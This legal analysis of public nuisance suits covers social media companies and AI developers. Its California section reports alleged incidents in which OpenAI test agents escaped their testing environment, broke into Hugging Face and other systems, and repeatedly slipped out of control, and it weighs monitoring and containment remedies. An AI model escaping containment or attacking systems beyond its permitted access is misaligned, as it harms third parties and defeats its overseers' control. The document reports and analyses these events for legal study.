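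Mexico also tried to use the exception, accusing American gun manufacturers of aiding illegal sales by dealers who supplied drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the PLCAA barred the suit. Mexico had alleged that the manufacturers knew some dealers were selling to traffickers and did too little about it, but it had not identified particular dealers whom they deliberately helped. The justices held that selling a lawful product in the ordinary way is not aiding a crime, even if the seller knows that some buyers will misuse it. The decision interprets the exception and does not set a general rule for nuisance suits, but any company whose product has many lawful users can cite its reasoning about knowledge.

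### School districts turn from vaping to social media

School districts developed their case against social media in suits against Juul, the e-cigarette maker. Starting in 2019, more than a thousand districts accused Juul of marketing nicotine to teenagers and leaving schools to pay for counseling, discipline and vape detectors. Juul settled with them and thousands of other plaintiffs in December 2022. Its investor Altria settled in May 2023, during a trial over San Francisco's schools, so no jury ruled on the districts' theory. By then, Seattle's school district had brought a similar suit against social media companies.

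Juul sold nicotine, whereas social media companies mostly deliver material that other people posted. Section 230, a 1996 federal provision, protects online services from liability as publishers of that material, and the First Amendment protects many of their own choices about what to publish. The districts therefore sued over the platforms' design, arguing that it causes compulsive use regardless of what the posts contain.

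More than a thousand of their suits are in an MDL before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California. She asked, in effect, whether a company could fix each design feature without changing what it publishes or how it publishes it. She summarized the results in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

| Subject | Claims the judge allowed | Claims the judge barred |
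|---|---|---|
| Time on the platform | No opt-in limits on the length and frequency of sessions | No default limits; no blocks at night or during school; a feed without a beginning or end |
| Accounts, age and parents | Weak age checks; weak parental controls and notifications; accounts that are harder to delete than to create | Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers; publishing children's locations |
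| Content and notifications | Filters that alter a user's appearance; no labels on edited images; poor tools for reporting child sexual abuse material | Algorithms that promote addictive use; short, disappearing or private content; the timing and clustering of notifications |

The barred column contains much of what people usually mean when they call social media addictive. The distinctions can also be very fine. A district may blame a company for failing to offer a time limit that teenagers can turn on, but not for failing to turn one on by default. Yet Meta projected that more than 99% of teenage Instagram users would not use its time-limit feature. The district's lawyers cited the projection as evidence that Meta knew the feature was inadequate, but it also suggests that a better opt-in limit might not have changed much.

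#### The Breathitt ruling

The bellwether case chosen for the first trial came from the Breathitt County school district, which has about 1,600 students in rural Kentucky. The district sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube for negligence and public nuisance. In February 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case without a trial.

The companies objected that Breathitt's evidence concerned social media in general and did not separate the effects of the allowed features from those of the barred ones. In a 2021 survey, for example, 19.2% of the district's sixth graders reported checking social media every couple of minutes, but the survey did not show why. The judge replied that Kentucky, like California, requires only that a company's conduct be a substantial factor in the harm. Breathitt had evidence that each platform had the allowed defects, that its students used all of the platforms, and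 that the defects encouraged compulsive use. She thought a jury could infer the rest and divide responsibility among the companies. She was much more generous to Breathitt than the Orange County judge had been to the governments in California's first opioid trial.

Breathitt was less successful on abatement. It wanted the companies to fund a fifteen-year mental health plan, and it asked the jury to award the cost as future damages and the judge to order the companies to pay whatever the jury did not award. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this as "two bites at the apple". Federal courts will not grant an equitable remedy, such as an abatement order, when damages would serve the same purpose, so Breathitt could seek the money only from the jury. Governments in federal court therefore lose one of the main attractions of a nuisance suit, the chance to obtain a large fund without a jury. Gonzalez Rogers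 left open an injunction requiring changes to the platforms.

She also allowed a claim that the companies had failed to warn of specific dangers they knew about. That claim could bring some of the barred features back into a trial, because a company can warn parents about a feature without changing it.

Carolyn Kuhl, a state judge in Los Angeles, had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024, dismissing school districts' claims in California's parallel litigation because their losses derived from injuries to their students. Gonzalez Rogers saw a closer connection between the districts and the companies, because there was evidence that the companies had targeted schools. For example, a Meta employee suggested in 2015 optimizing for "sneaking a look at your phone under your desk" in chemistry class. If appeals courts prefer Kuhl's view, most of the districts' cases could fail even with good evidence.

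#### What $27 million is worth as a precedent

All four companies settled before the June trial. Meta paid $9 million, Snap and ByteDance (which owns TikTok) paid $8 million each, and Alphabet (which owns YouTube) paid $2.01 million, according to records seen by Reuters (2026). The total of about $27 million was more than the district's annual budget. Breathitt had asked for over $60 million, according to JURIST's *Meta settles first lawsuit over harm to children’s mental health* (2026).

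Breathitt's $27 million settlement comes to about $16,900 per student. Tucson's school district in Arizona, whose trial is scheduled for February 2027, wants more than $1.1 billion for about 40,000 students, or about $27,500 each. Tucson would receive about $675 million at Breathitt's rate per student, but $27 million if every district received the same amount. The Next Web's *Social media companies paid a school district more than its annual budget* used the per-district amount to estimate a total of $35 billion for 1,300 districts.

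Neither calculation is a good forecast. The companies paid roughly nine times Breathitt's past losses, which its experts put at no more than about $3.1 million, nearly all of it staff time. They were probably paying mostly to avoid the first trial, which would have cost them about as much in a district of any size. Snap paid almost as much as Meta, though it is far smaller. The companies also had reason to fear a jury, because one in Los Angeles had awarded $6 million in March to a young woman who sued Meta and YouTube over addictive design.

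Early plaintiffs often get more than later ones. In the opioid litigation, the first two Ohio counties received $260 million, or about $145 per resident, while the distributors' national settlement came to about $63 per American. The other districts also sue under the laws of many different states, some of which may not allow the claim.

### New Mexico's judgment against Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in its own state court and took the case to judgment. In the first stage, in March 2026, a jury imposed a $375 million penalty under the state's consumer protection law for misleading the public about its platforms' safety and exploiting children's inexperience. Section 230 is less of an obstacle to a deception claim because it protects companies from liability for what other people post, not for their own statements.

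The nuisance claim went to a judge, Bryan Biedscheid, who ruled for the state in August. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). He also ordered design changes to the platforms. The federal rule that stopped Breathitt from seeking an abatement fund did not bind him.

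Meta's appeal will be an important test of the nuisance theory. New Mexico's higher courts could agree with Oklahoma's that paying for treatment is not abatement. The design changes raise a separate problem under Section 230 and the First Amendment, and that problem grows the more the changes affect how Meta selects and presents other people's posts. The consumer-law penalty does not depend on the nuisance remedies, so it could survive even if the fund and the design changes do not.

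### Meta's settlement with most of the states

Twenty-nine states sued Meta together in federal court in 2023, and a trial on the claims of four of them began before Gonzalez Rogers on August 18, 2026. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the same day, according to *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026), in Mealey's. The list of participants in the Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) does not include Florida, New Mexico or Texas.

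The $17 billion usually cited is the most Meta could pay. It must pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, 2026). It owes the remaining $5 billion or so only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay a matching amount (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Even the full sum would average $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

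Meta also agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., no notifications during school hours, and the option of a non-personalized feed, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night block. Several of these terms address features that Gonzalez Rogers had ruled the school districts could not sue over. The settlement gave the states protections they might not have won at trial, because a company can agree to changes that a court might have no power to impose.

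The settlement is weak evidence for public nuisance, however, because California's suit relied on its false advertising and unfair competition laws and on the federal statute protecting children's data online. Such consumer laws can impose a penalty for each violation, so the total can grow quickly on a platform with millions of young users. Meta had told the court that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts told Ortutay and Chan that sum was unlikely or impossible. The agreement also resolved the states' claims over Facebook's sharing of users' data with firms such as Cambridge Analytica. It did not resolve the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), so Meta still faces Tucson's nuisance claim.

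## AI developers: the suits filed in 2026 and how well the theory fits

Most of the states that sued OpenAI in 2026 relied on the kind of consumer law that had just led to the Meta settlement. Florida and California also pleaded public nuisance, Florida over what OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, tells its users, and California over experimental models that broke into other people's computers during OpenAI's tests. Nuisance law fits California's accusation much better.

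### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court on June 1, 2026. Of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), four are under the state's deceptive practices law, five are ordinary injury and fraud claims, and the last is for public nuisance. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and made teenagers addicted to it, while OpenAI advertised it as safe. When the state investigated a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

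The nuisance count runs eleven paragraphs and adds almost no facts. Florida argues that the conduct behind its other nine claims has also harmed public health and safety, and it asks for an injunction and money to abate the nuisance. A judge who agrees with Oklahoma's Supreme Court will see the count as a product liability claim under another name. The count would help Florida most if a court dismissed the product claims on the ground that the state is not itself an injured user.

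The complaint lists three lawyers from a private firm, Keller Postman, alongside the state's own, but does not give their fee terms. Florida lets its attorney general hire lawyers on contingency but caps their total fee at $50 million. If Keller Postman is working on contingency, OpenAI could make the paint companies' objection with more force, because Florida wants to change a product that is still on the market.

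### Nine more states choose consumer law

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14. Each state filed in its own courts, but the eight complaints share counsel and long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) describes them all as consumer protection suits. Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia did not include public nuisance among the laws they cited when they announced their suits, according to Carolino's *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (2026). West Virginia relied on consumer law even though a federal appeals court had read the state's nuisance law broadly the year before.

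Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded that it had added parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

Texas followed on October 23. Its petition repeats several of Florida's phrases word for word but has only two counts, both under statutes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). Relying on statutes makes sense because a state suing over deception does not have to prove a public right or the company's control.

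OpenAI still faces some of the pressure that made opioid companies settle. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counted around 80 injury and state suits against the company in October. A judge has also granted a petition to coordinate private suits in California (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

### California's suit over escaped agents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centers on an incident in July. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, got out of OpenAI's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack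 only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

According to the state, OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards when it tests its models, yet it assured the public that it kept the tests under strict control. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI later admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it refused to provide details of all the incidents. Other targets allegedly included foreign government databases of health information and OpenAI's own critical systems. California still has to prove all of this.

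The state pleads public nuisance and unfair competition, and seeks abatement, an injunction and civil penalties. Only government lawyers appear on the complaint, so the contingency-fee dispute should not arise. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI about $200,000, which is trivial for a company valued at over $1.4 trillion in Texas's petition, according to Bot Mutiny. The state could collect far more by counting every customer whom OpenAI misled, but an abatement order would be its main way to change how OpenAI tests models.

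### Is there a public right?

Florida's weakest point is showing that a public right was violated. People use ChatGPT individually, so a court may see only many private injuries. Florida can reply that its nuisance statute covers harm to the health of citizens in general, though Oklahoma's opioid claim failed despite that state's broad statute. The shootings help Florida more, because the victims may never have used ChatGPT and safety in public places is a traditional public right. But a gunman's own decision comes between the chatbot and the harm, and most of the changes Florida wants OpenAI to make are unrelated to shootings.

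In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that companies owe the people who use their algorithms duties of care and loyalty, somewhat as a doctor does, and that they owe everyone else a duty not to push the costs of their operations onto the public. He called a breach of this second duty "algorithmic nuisance", by analogy with pollution. Balkin was writing before ChatGPT and was worried mainly about companies that use data to judge people, but his distinction between users and the public would put most of Florida's claims outside nuisance and California's inside it.

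California argues that the internet is a shared resource, like a highway, and that people who rely on it should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI's best reply is that Hugging Face's servers are private property, that Hugging Face can sue for its own losses, and that 80 break-ins would be 80 private injuries. That reply would probably win in Rhode Island. California's code, however, defines a public nuisance as one that affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons". Its courts have already treated private homes as a community resource, and the internet fits that description more easily because nearly everyone uses it.

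The state would still have to show how the attacks affected Californians. An agent that broke into OpenAI's own systems did not interfere with anyone else's rights, although the incident may be evidence of bad security.

OpenAI can also argue that its tests were reasonable. Developers remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, because they learn very little from a model that refuses every dangerous request. California can accept this and still object to how OpenAI contained the models. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other attorneys general made the same complaint in a letter to OpenAI, writing that it had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated.

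Florida has a harder argument to make because it claims that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh any benefit of having it. A court is unlikely to accept that about something with so many ordinary uses. The state would also have to separate the harmful conversations from the useful ones, as the Orange County judge required for opioid prescriptions.

### Control, and models that anyone can download

OpenAI keeps running ChatGPT and can change or withdraw a model at any time, whereas paint makers lost control of their product when they sold it. That difference matters in Florida, where a judge dismissed Miami-Dade County's nuisance claim against gun makers in 1999 because the companies did not control the activity that caused the harm. An appeals court upheld the dismissal.

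OpenAI's best defense is that it controls the software but not the user, who decides whether to follow ChatGPT's advice. Walgreens did not control doctors or patients either, and it still lost to San Francisco. OpenAI's systems process every conversation, much as pharmacists see every prescription. But Florida made it harder to argue that OpenAI keeps control of ChatGPT when it alleged, in its product liability counts, that ChatGPT is defective when it "leaves Defendants' control". That wording is standard in product liability claims over goods such as ladders and drugs. Courts let plaintiffs plead inconsistent theories, but OpenAI will surely quote the phrase to dispute that it has control.

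For the Hugging Face attack, control should be the easiest element to prove. OpenAI built the agents, gave them their tasks and chose the environment. It could argue that it had lost control by the time they did any damage, and California's complaint uses that phrase repeatedly. That defense seems weak, because a farmer whose cattle wander onto a highway would not escape liability by saying he had lost control of them.

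Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. The developer then cannot monitor or recall the model, and other people can remove its safeguards, which puts the developer in a position close to that of the paint makers. A nuisance claim would probably fail in a state that requires the defendant to have control of the product. In California, a government would have to show that the developer knowingly promoted a hazardous use, which is difficult for a general-purpose model with many lawful uses.

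So the control test favors a developer that gives up its power to prevent harm, which is a bad incentive. Negligence law avoids this problem because a court can ask whether publishing the weights was careless.

### A company's own warnings as proof of knowledge

Plaintiffs in the lead paint cases had to use old magazines and trade association reports to establish what the companies knew, whereas AI developers often publish their fears. Texas opens its petition with a 2015 remark by Altman that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Florida cites warnings of human extinction to show that OpenAI and Altman knew ChatGPT could cause harm.

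These statements prove little under the test from the California lead-paint case, which requires actual knowledge of the hazard. Believing that future AI could be catastrophic is different from knowing that an existing chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves. Florida alleges more specifically that Altman pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review even though OpenAI's own scientists had urged precautions. In its nuisance count, Florida also alleges that OpenAI knew of risks that made ChatGPT unsafe. Elsewhere it alleges only that the company "knew, or should have known" that the chatbot's design would create a nuisance, and proving that OpenAI should have known would not be enough in California.

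Bonta's evidence relates more closely to the hazard. OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and the lead-paint judges did not require companies to know exactly how the harm would happen. California has a strong case if OpenAI knew that agents had already escaped. Missing the signs would perhaps be careless, but it would not amount to knowledge. The same question applies to the figure of 80, because incidents that OpenAI discovered after July cannot show what it knew in July. They are evidence of what it knows now, which may be enough for an order about future tests.

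California courts may not require proof of actual knowledge here. They adopted that requirement for companies that had sold a lawful product, whereas OpenAI was running the tests itself. Under the Restatement, a defendant can also be liable for an unintended nuisance if it was negligent or its activity was abnormally dangerous.

Developers will argue that using their warnings against them would discourage future warnings. This argument has some merit, but silence would protect them less than they might hope. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents, and a company that never warned anyone looks worse when those documents come out.

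### Abating a harm that has not happened yet

Courts can stop a nuisance before it injures anyone, but they usually require proof that the harm is very likely. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine and remove the waste. Nobody had been hurt yet, but experts had testified that the ground would probably sink and release the chemicals. One justice added that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe.

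California can point to an actual attack and a record of other incidents, so it can plausibly argue that more will follow. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The Illinois justice's approach would help with that risk, but a judge would need some estimate of its probability, and experts disagree enormously about it.

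It is also unclear what a judge should order. Several attorneys general have made ambitious requests:

- The coalition behind the August letter asked OpenAI to stop all tests like the one that led to the attack until it can show that it controls them, according to the Iowa Attorney General.
- Texas wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*.
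- Some of the eight states' demands would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua.

The last request is probably unworkable, because a defendant has to be able to tell what would violate an injunction, and there is no accepted test for alignment. Texas's proposal would make one expert the licensing authority for a national product. A judge could more easily order OpenAI to cut its test systems off from the internet, monitor them continuously, report every escape by a deadline and pay for outside inspections. Those terms resemble what courts already require of people who run dangerous sites. But they would bind only OpenAI, and its competitors run similar tests.

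An abatement fund fits the testing case less well than it fit lead paint, where all the money could go toward removing a known hazard. A court might make OpenAI pay to repair weaknesses that its agents exploited. Florida could ask for treatment programs like those in the New Mexico judgment, but an appeals court might reject them, as Oklahoma's did.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 protects a company from liability for other people's content, but not for content it helped create. ChatGPT composes its own sentences, so on a natural reading the law doesn't protect OpenAI for most of them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same about AI-generated text at a Supreme Court argument in 2023. OpenAI's best reply is that users write the prompts and that the model sometimes only repeats what is on a website. A court might accept that for a quoted web page, but is unlikely to accept it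 for a message encouraging suicide.

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. People have a right to receive information, and OpenAI says the information ChatGPT gave before the Florida State shooting was factual and public. A court could order age checks or parental controls without deciding what ChatGPT may say, but an order forbidding whole subjects would be much harder to defend. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. That suit, over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, did not resolve the question because the developer, Character.AI, settled it and four others in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*.

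Neither defense helps OpenAI much against the claim over its tests, since breaking into a computer is not publishing.

### Other claims that might work better

The best-known academic proposals for AI liability rely on parts of tort law other than public nuisance. Catherine Sharkey's *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) favors product liability. That theory fits many of Florida's accusations, and Florida also pleads it. It fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because the agents were running on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing.

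Gabriel Weil would treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, making developers liable for harm even if they had been careful. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he also proposes punitive damages for near misses, because no company could pay for a catastrophe afterward. The July attack looks like the kind of warning he had in mind. But courts have limited this kind of strict liability to a short list of activities, such as blasting, and many would hesitate to add software development.

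Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote a 2024 RAND primer on AI and tort law that also covers nuisance, favors negligence. A negligence plaintiff must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is close to what California is really arguing, and doesn't have to show a public right or continuing control. But negligence law normally requires an injured plaintiff and compensates for harm that has already happened, so an attorney general who wants to prevent the next escape has a good reason to plead nuisance.

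### Could Congress or the courts stop the suits?

Congress could end the suits with a statute like the one that protects gun makers, which also covered pending cases, but it has not been eager to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order that December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but the order cannot override state law by itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said there will be "no liability shield" for AI's safety risks, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

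Whether a federal law would block public nuisance suits against AI developers would depend on its wording. A ban on state laws written for AI might not block them, because public nuisance law is centuries old and applies to everyone, but a ban on state "requirements" could, because the Supreme Court has sometimes read that word to include injury suits.

Even without a new statute, OpenAI can argue that one state should not set rules for models that people use everywhere. The oil companies are making a similar argument in the Boulder case, and a broad ruling for them would help OpenAI. It would help less against California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, because the Supreme Court's 1987 paper mill decision let people sue under the law of the state where the pollution began.

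OpenAI has also raised a broader defense, arguing in a private suit by a Hawaii plaintiff that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Taken literally, that argument would excuse a developer from liability for almost any injury until Congress acted. Courts have decided suits against car and drug makers without waiting for Congress to settle policy on either product.

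Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern AI because judges and juries would set the rules piecemeal. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that private bodies, authorized and supervised by government, certify developers. A certified developer would be protected from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models. This protection could defeat some of Florida's claims, including those over the shootings. It would not cover California's claim over the July attack, because that attack happened during OpenAI's own tests and involved no customer.
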